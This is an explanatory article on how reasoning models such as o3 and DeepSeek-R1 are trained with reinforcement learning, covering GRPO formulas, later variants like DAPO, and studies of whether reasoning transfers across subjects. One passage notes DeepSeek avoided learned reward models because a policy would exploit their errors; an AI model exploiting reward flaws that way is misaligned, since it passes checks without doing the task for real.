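OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, three months after o1. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reports that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a new set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous record was 2%. It also solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified.

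The most surprising result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but meant to be unfamiliar to a model. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and o1 pro, the most expensive version of o1, had scored about 50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It estimates that each puzzle cost $26 at the lower score and $4,560 at the higher one, compared with about $5 to hire a person. OpenAI had trained the version of o3 tested here on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

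François Chollet, who created the test, guessed that o3 used something like AlphaZero's tree search. Lambert concluded from the token counts that o3 was most likely something simpler, o1's method on a larger scale. In the expensive run, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each of 100 puzzles and used 5.7 billion tokens, or about 56,000 per attempt, and a single chain of thought can be that long.

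## How does the training work, step by step?

OpenAI did not publish the details of o1, but DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025 and later added many settings and experiments in a revised version. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes the Kimi report as more detailed than R1's but the model as less influential. According to Wolfe's *GRPO++*, most open reasoning models since then have used R1's algorithm, GRPO.

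DeepSeek trained two models. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL without imitating any worked solutions, so it shows most clearly what RL does. R1 went through several more stages that made its output more readable and useful for ordinary requests. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

### One training step

R1-Zero's training repeated the same cycle about 10,400 times:

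1. The trainer picks 32 questions from mathematics, programming, science and logic.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, or 512 attempts in all.
3. A program gives each attempt one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format.
4. The trainer compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive if it did better than average and negative if it did worse.
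5. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and gave it a format reward for using the reasoning tags. The prompt included no advice on how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would develop under RL.

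The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could easily find it. In Lambert's example, which asks for the sum of all the prime numbers below 20, the program checks the box for 77 and ignores everything else. For programming questions, the program ran the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek's programming questions included 8,000 bugs from real projects on the site GitHub, and its 15,000 logic questions included ciphers and number puzzles.

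To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at once, enough for 16 training steps. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the version that wrote the attempts, and GRPO's formula has to account for the difference.

### The GRPO formulas

GRPO calculates the advantage of attempt i as:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

- G is the number of attempts at the question, here 16.
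- rᵢ is the reward for attempt i.
- mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

The average is the baseline from the policy-gradient rule. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 use the right format, so only the accuracy reward differs. Its average is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

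| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none wrong |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so GRPO does not solve the sparse reward problem.

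The trainer then adjusts the parameters θ to raise this objective, averaged over the questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢ ]

ρᵢ = πθ(yᵢ | x) / πold(yᵢ | x)

Dᵢ = uᵢ − ln uᵢ − 1, where uᵢ = πref(yᵢ | x) / πθ(yᵢ | x)

- x is the question, yᵢ is attempt i, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all G attempts.
- πθ is the policy that the trainer is updating, and πold is the policy that wrote the attempts.
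- ρᵢ is the ratio between the probabilities that these two policies give to the attempt. It is 1 before the first update, and 1.1 once the attempt has become 10% more likely.
- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is ρᵢ kept within the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.
- ε sets the width of that range.
- πref is the reference policy, an earlier copy of the model.
- Dᵢ estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference, as a KL divergence. It is 0 if both give the attempt the same probability and positive otherwise.
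- β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

At the first update after the model writes its attempts, every ρᵢ is 1, so the gradient of ρᵢAᵢ is Aᵢ times the gradient of log πθ(yᵢ | x). Apart from the penalty, this is the ordinary policy-gradient rule with the advantage Aᵢ in place of r − b.

Clipping keeps the later updates from changing the model too much based on one batch. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a correct attempt stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely, and a wrong attempt stops once it has become 20% less likely, because moving the probability further no longer raises J. If an attempt's probability has moved in the wrong direction, "min" selects the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it. DeepSeek found that a large clipping range improved GRPO's results.

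The drift penalty was weak, with β at 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed but not how much it could change overall. In RLHF with PPO, by contrast, the usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that these penalties add up over a long answer, which can discourage the model from writing one.

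GRPO's main advantage over PPO is convenience. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, and PPO did considerably worse with one of its settings at the usual value. After DeepSeek tuned that setting, PPO nearly caught up, but it still needed a separate value model.

### Rewards from rules

Lambert and his colleagues coined the name "RL with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training in their work on Tulu 3. They first thought of calling it RL with ground-truth rewards, but a verifier does not always need a known answer. For example, one set of tests can check many different programs that solve the same problem.

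DeepSeek used no learned reward models for R1-Zero because it expected the policy to exploit their errors over a long training run. A fixed rule leaves less to exploit. DeepSeek also found it safe to have a language model compare a short answer with a known correct one. That model only has to judge whether the two answers match, not whether an argument is good.

Fixed rules still misgrade some answers. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that a rule may reject a correct answer because the model wrote it in a different form. This error lowers the attempt's reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to trigger it.

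### Longer chains of thought

On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, or 86.7% with majority voting. The first version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%. On MATH, accuracy rose most on the hardest problems. R1-Zero soon solved 90–95% of problems in the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

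The model's average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. DeepSeek cut answers off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. The model almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and began to use it much more often around the time the limit doubled.

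DeepSeek's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model squared both sides twice and got a complicated fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation to check its steps. Within days, several projects reported similar moments in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe these reports in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, but doubt that RL creates this behavior.

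The extra length seems to help. DeepSeek tested the finished R1 on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. On correct attempts, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers barely improved its score, even though those answers together were longer than one of R1's. Independent attempts cannot build on each other the way steps in a single chain of thought can. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

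Some of the growth in length may also be a side effect of the algorithm. In its common form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, two months after R1's release.

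*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones, and that the extra length came disproportionately from wrong answers. However, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. The bias can explain why wrong answers get longer, but not why R1's correct answers are longer on harder problems, or why accuracy rose along with length. Longer answers alone are therefore not evidence of better reasoning, but R1-Zero's gains in accuracy are real.

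### What outcome rewards did to the text

R1-Zero's rewards depended on the final answer and the tags, so nothing in the training encouraged text that people could read. The model mixed languages within a single chain of thought, probably because its pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. After the reasoning, it usually gave the answer without an explanation. It also got worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, V3-Base scored 58.6% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%.

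When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this slight drop to make the reasoning easier to read. The result could mean that mixing languages helps a little with some problems, but one experiment on a small model is weak evidence for that.

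### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of questions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, used these as examples to rewrite the rest, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base to imitate them.
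2. **RL on reasoning.** This worked much as it had for R1-Zero, with the language-consistency reward added.
3. **A second round of imitation.** The model from stage 2 wrote new solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. It then went back to V3-Base and trained it on all 800,000.
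4. **RL on all kinds of requests.** Rules scored the reasoning questions, and reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows scores after each stage. The Codeforces row gives a rating, and the others give percentages. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the tested model's answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model. The score is how often it prefers the tested model's answer, adjusted for length.

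| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Stage 1 made the model much better at following instructions. It also made the model worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. RL in stage 2 recovered most of the loss on AIME and barely changed the score on IF-Eval. The last stage had its largest effect on everyday requests.

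R1 is far more useful than R1-Zero overall, but R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA Diamond and on CNMO, where it led by more than nine points. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have the potential to go beyond what people would think to teach. These two results are consistent with that but don't show which of R1's added training stages lowered the scores.

The friendly first-person tone of R1's reasoning also came from DeepSeek's choices, not from RL. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose "I" for the cold-start examples because users find it more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style is not a sign of human-like intelligence and may lead people to trust the model too much.

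### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek also trained six smaller open models to imitate the 800,000 examples from stage 3, a method called distillation. It did no RL on these models. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
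| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics but scored far below it on science questions, which also require a lot of knowledge. So R1's way of working through a calculation is easier to train into a small model than its factual knowledge.

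DeepSeek also compared distillation with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. The distilled version also scored higher on MATH, GPQA Diamond and a programming test. Distillation took much less compute for the small model, but it needs a stronger model to learn from, and DeepSeek had already used RL to train one about 20 times as large. DeepSeek expects that further progress will still take better base models and more RL.

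In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the small model writes its own attempts, as in RL, and the large model scores them token by token. This gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end. Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why* that Alibaba's Qwen team used the method to reach a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation that RL needed.

### How later recipes changed the algorithm

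Other groups found DeepSeek's results hard to reproduce from the first version of its paper. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, they reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. Their paper, *DAPO* (2025), describes a series of changes that raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. The table gives the percentage score after each change.

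| Change, in the order they added it | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning counts as wrong if it runs out of room | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | The model's attempts become nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | A sudden cutoff gives little warning | 41 |
| Give every token the same weight | Each token in a long answer counts for too little | 42 |
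| Replace questions whose attempts all succeed or all fail | The model learns nothing from them | 50 |

Replacing questions helped most, but each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so a different order could have changed how much each appeared to help. As the model improved, it got more and more questions right on every attempt, which left fewer useful questions in each batch. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with both right and wrong attempts. This takes more attempts per step, but the model reached the same accuracy sooner.

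DAPO's change to clipping encourages exploration. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because its cap of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. Ordinary clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. DAPO raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. It also removed the drift penalty, because a reasoning model has to move far from its base model anyway.

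Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler change, called Dr. GRPO. It removes the division by answer length, and also the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If the model solves a question with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it means that, apart from clipping and the drift penalty, GRPO with large groups does not maximize p itself but:

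2 · arcsin(√p)

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains this result, which comes from earlier work. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.1 at p = 1/16. A small gain on a question the model solves once in 16 attempts therefore counts about twice as much as the same gain on a question it solves half the time. This extra weight on hard questions can be useful, so whether it is a flaw depends on the goal. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which builds on DAPO, deliberately increases the advantages according to difficulty.

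Another change addressed a problem with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A small update can change which parts handle a token, and the token's probability may then jump. The usual form of GRPO calculates the ratio ρ separately for each token, so these jumps can make training collapse. GSPO, from the Qwen team, calculates one ratio for the whole answer, and Verma credits it with preventing such collapses. However, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO and worsens the length bias.

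Li and colleagues warn against crediting the algorithm alone for a better score, because two groups can use the same algorithm with different questions, verifiers and base models. For example, besides changing the algorithm, DAPO's developers rewrote their 17,000 mathematics questions so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check with far fewer mistakes.

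## Does reasoning learned on checkable problems carry over to other subjects?

DeepSeek and the groups that followed it trained their reasoning models mostly on questions whose answers a program can check. Whether this leads to general reasoning depends partly on how well what the models learn transfers to other kinds of work. Since 2025, several groups have measured this by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Gains transfer well between mathematics, programming and science, only partly to open-ended conversation, and poorly to using software tools and to law, medicine and finance.

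### The dispute in 2024 and 2025

The release of o1 left the question open, since raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics and programming but not on some language tasks. In November 2024, Aidan McLaughlin argued in the essay *The Problem with Reasoners* that "o1-style reasoners do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". McLaughlin said OpenAI had trained o1 on subjects where answers are easy to verify and hoped that the models would generalize to all the others. He cited philosophy as a subject without a usable reward. A developer could use a teacher's grades as the reward, but the program would then never surpass the teacher.

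The essay's evidence was thin. McLaughlin compared an early version of R1 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary language model, on writing a haiku, and could not tell from the reasoning which was which. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, o1-mini did no better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But neither comparison used the same model before and after RL. The o1-mini result, for example, could come from the model's small size rather than a failure of transfer.

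McLaughlin also noted that o1-preview and o1-mini never seemed to think for more than about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning team reportedly agreed that this was a problem but said more RL would fix it. McLaughlin feared that more RL would erode the models' other abilities. In the forum post *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughin*, one reader replied that training only needs a way of judging answers that is slightly better than the model's own guesses, not perfect verification.

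That reply is about extending rewards to new subjects, which is a separate matter from transfer. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguished the two in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, written soon after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025:

1. Outside mathematics and programming, where can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems?
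2. How much does progress in those areas spill over into other tasks?

Toner argued that at least one of the answers had to be favorable for rapid progress to continue. She also pointed out that a question can have a definite answer that is hard to check. For example, finding out whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical takes an experiment. A poem that has to meet fixed constraints has no single right answer, but checking whether it meets them is fairly easy.

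Toner expected some spillover because reasoning models learn tactics that are useful almost anywhere, such as going back after a mistake or splitting a problem into parts. Her best guess was that automatic grading would reach a few more areas, and that models would then need only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to do very well in many others. She did not think existing products could settle the question. OpenAI had trained Deep Research on browsing tasks but had not said how many. The tool would be an example of transfer if it needed only a few because o3 had already learned to reason, but an example of extending rewards to a new area if it needed a huge number.

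Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a more specific forecast in *The promise of reasoning models* in early 2025. It predicted that AI would become superhuman only at "pure reasoning tasks", meaning abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify. It gave AI about a 60% chance of outdoing top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027. It expected agents that can reliably operate a computer to take significantly longer, because tasks such as video editing require fine judgment that isn't written down anywhere, and feedback on each decision is slow and expensive. By late 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, but both sides of the dispute had expected RL to do well there.

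### Between mathematics, programming and science

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests transfer in Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 14 million examples, then trained separate copies with RL, each on one kind of task. The table shows scores in percent. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and BFCL tests whether a model can call software tools correctly.

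| RL on | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 79.5 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
| Programming | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 78.7 | 50.6 |
| Science | 64.7 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 67.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 90.9 | 50.6 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
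| All five together | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 60.7 |

Every kind of training raised scores in mathematics, programming and science. Training on mathematics raised scores on GPQA Diamond more than training on science did. The researchers suspect that the test depends more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. But training on the other four kinds of task barely changed performance on tool use. The researchers say this is because those tasks never involve calling a tool or interacting over several rounds.

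In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. RL on mathematics questions alone raised its score from 13.0% to 55.7% on AIME 2024, from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA Diamond. These results contradict McLaughlin's claim if it covers all subjects outside the training set.

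Huan and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written to the same questions. It did nearly as well on AIME (52.0%), but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 21.9%. Its IF-Eval score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the score of the copy trained with RL stayed about the same, at 70.0%. RL reinforces the model's own attempts, and they found that it changed the model's output much less than imitation did. The words it affected most included logical ones such as "but" and "so". RL doesn't always preserve other abilities, though, and R1-Zero's IF-Eval score fell by 12 points during its much longer training.

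Transfer is also weaker on harder tests. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a collection of checkable questions in six subjects. They trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from one subject at a time. Training on other subjects clearly helped on easier tests, such as HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but helped much less on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench.

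The difficulty of the training questions also mattered. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions of mixed difficulty and another only on the harder ones. The copy trained on harder questions scored higher on the AIME mathematics test (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a test of easy programming (73.1% versus 82.3%).

### Law, medicine and finance

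The least favorable results come from subjects that depend on knowledge and interpretation. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open RL-trained models with the models they started from, using 16 tests in mathematics, programming, and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, the RL-trained models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

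The results behind these averages varied widely. Six of the 18 models improved outside their training subjects, and three fell by more than 20 points. Eight did worse even in the subjects they had trained on, so RL worked poorly for much of the sample. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 in the knowledge-intensive subjects.

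Since the 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of the smallest model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 (1.5 billion parameters), using the same settings but a different subject for each: mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects. Each copy trained on 40,000 questions. No copy improved significantly overall on tests outside its own subject. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points overall on the other tests. It improved in programming but got worse in the knowledge-intensive subjects.

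The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved significantly in mathematics but got worse at questions of that kind. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the more structured kind, so practice in law or medicine can help with mathematics. But this result is weak evidence that such practice helps, because the model got worse at the kind of question it was trained on.

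The starting model also limits what this experiment can show, because it had already learned from R1's solutions in many subjects. The experiment therefore measured the effect of more RL on a small model that could already reason. When Hu and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B instead, training on mathematics raised scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere.

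### Open-ended conversation

A model trained on mathematics usually sees different prompts from one trained on conversation, and its reward comes from a program that checks answers instead of from a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately in *Where and What to Reward?* They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly scientific and technical), or ordinary chat requests. The verifier was a fixed rule for mathematics and, for the mixed subjects, a small model that compared each answer with a reference answer.

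The table shows scores in percent. MATH500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems, and the AIME scores are averages over 2024, 2025 and 2026. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
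| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to results in mathematics and programming. The copy trained on chat never saw a correct answer, but it nearly matched the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier. Training with the verifier still gave slightly better results on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already partly account for whether an answer is correct.

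Conversational performance depended on both the type of reward and the choice of training prompts. Switching from a verifier to a reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics, and 12.7 points when they covered many subjects. With the reward model, switching from mathematics prompts to chat added another 26.9 points. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, did not make up the difference, scoring 30.3%.

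Training on mathematics raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on conversation raised it far more. Part of the gain from mathematics probably came from the base model learning to answer at all.

### What counts as another subject

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, which could lead two researchers to opposite conclusions about the same model. Hu and colleagues combined results for programming, medicine and law when they measured how a model trained on mathematics did in other subjects, so losses in medicine and law could cancel gains in programming. Huan and colleagues tested science, programming and planning, which have more in common with mathematics than medicine and law do.

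Transfer can be incomplete even within a subject. Ai2, a research institute, reports that RL on mathematics problems and puzzles raised scores by an average of 38 points on familiar types of problem. On moderately harder versions of the same problems, the gain was 19 points, and it leveled off as the problems became more complex.

### Familiarity from pretraining

Cheng and colleagues found that a model got better at mathematics, programming and science when it practiced almost any other subject. It barely improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables, or predicting a program's output without running it unless it practiced them directly. They think this is because pretraining text contains much more mathematics, programming and science, so RL on another subject may be enough to bring out what the model already knows.

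They could not test this explanation directly, because nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text its models learned from. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by pretraining their own very small models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The experiment had three steps:

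1. During pretraining, the model saw problems in setting A that took between 2 and 20 operations. In setting B it saw only two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how common these were.
2. RL then trained the model on problems of every length, half in each setting.
3. The researchers tested whether the model could solve long problems in setting B.

When setting B made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that familiarity with the setting from pretraining matters. The 1% figure may not apply to larger models or ordinary text.

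*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that what RL adds depends on the skills the base model already has, and that this is part of why studies disagree about it.

### Size and starting ability

Small models sometimes cannot reason well enough about a problem for RL to help. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, studied this with questions about cause and effect. They generated networks of ten yes-or-no variables, described in the prompt how each variable depends on others, and asked for a probability. There were three kinds of question:

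- **Association:** How likely is A if we observe B?
- **Intervention:** How likely is A if we make B happen?
- **Counterfactual:** Given what we observed, how likely would A have been if B had been different?

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one kind of question and tested them on all three kinds. An answer counted as correct only if the probability was within 0.01 of the true value. For comparison, they trained other copies to give the correct probability without any reasoning.

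RL did better than direct training on kinds of question the models had not practiced, but only at 7 and 32 billion parameters, not at 3 billion. Before RL, the smallest model tried to work through the calculation but rarely got it right, so it learned during RL to skip the calculation and just state a probability. The larger models learned to remove one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one enormous sum, and they made fewer errors in applying the rules of probability.

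Even the larger models had trouble with counterfactual questions. In the answers Lu and colleagues read, no model tried the standard method for these questions before or after RL, and describing the method in the prompt made little difference. The comparison also overstates the effect of RL, because only the models trained with RL wrote out their reasoning. On the other two kinds of question, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned without extra training than when it answered directly after training.

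The starting model can matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues' sample includes two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that developers had trained on programming using the same method. Outside programming, the smaller model lost 23.3 points and the larger one gained 24.3.

Studies disagree on whether larger models transfer more of what they learn. Lu and colleagues found that the gap between practiced and unpracticed questions generally shrank as models grew. Hu and colleagues found that gains in the training subject grew faster with model size than gains in other subjects.

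### Better reasoning or better formatting

A model can score higher without reasoning better by learning to give answers in the format the grading program expects. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a model trained on finance scored 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test, down from 3.3% before training. PubMedQA asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about a third. Both versions probably failed to give usable answers, in which case the drop is weak evidence about medical reasoning. Answer format may also partly explain changes of more than 20 points in either direction.

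This problem can also exaggerate transfer. Huan and colleagues calculated a transferability index for more than 20 open models:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. A positive index means gains in mathematics came with gains elsewhere. The index was consistently higher for models trained with RL than for those trained by imitation. But the index gives a lot of weight to tests with very low starting scores.

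The Qwen3-14B model that Huan and colleagues trained with RL had an index of 79.6 on other reasoning tests, mostly because its score on one planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The two copies trained by imitation scored about 69% on that test. All three may mainly have learned to answer in the right form.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) tests transfer between automatically generated tasks. Models trained on games improved by 21.8% in algebra even though they did poorly at the games. The researchers interpret this as a transferable skill in handling constraints, but learning how to present an answer could also explain it.

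Yin and colleagues checked for this effect on MATH500. For the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier, answers with sound reasoning but the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. So 7.0 of the 8.2 points it gained came from better reasoning. They don't report this analysis for HumanEval, where the rise from 58.5% to 82.9% is their main evidence of transfer to programming. *To Mix or To Merge* is less open to this objection, because its models had already imitated millions of well-formed answers before RL began.

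### Training on several subjects at once

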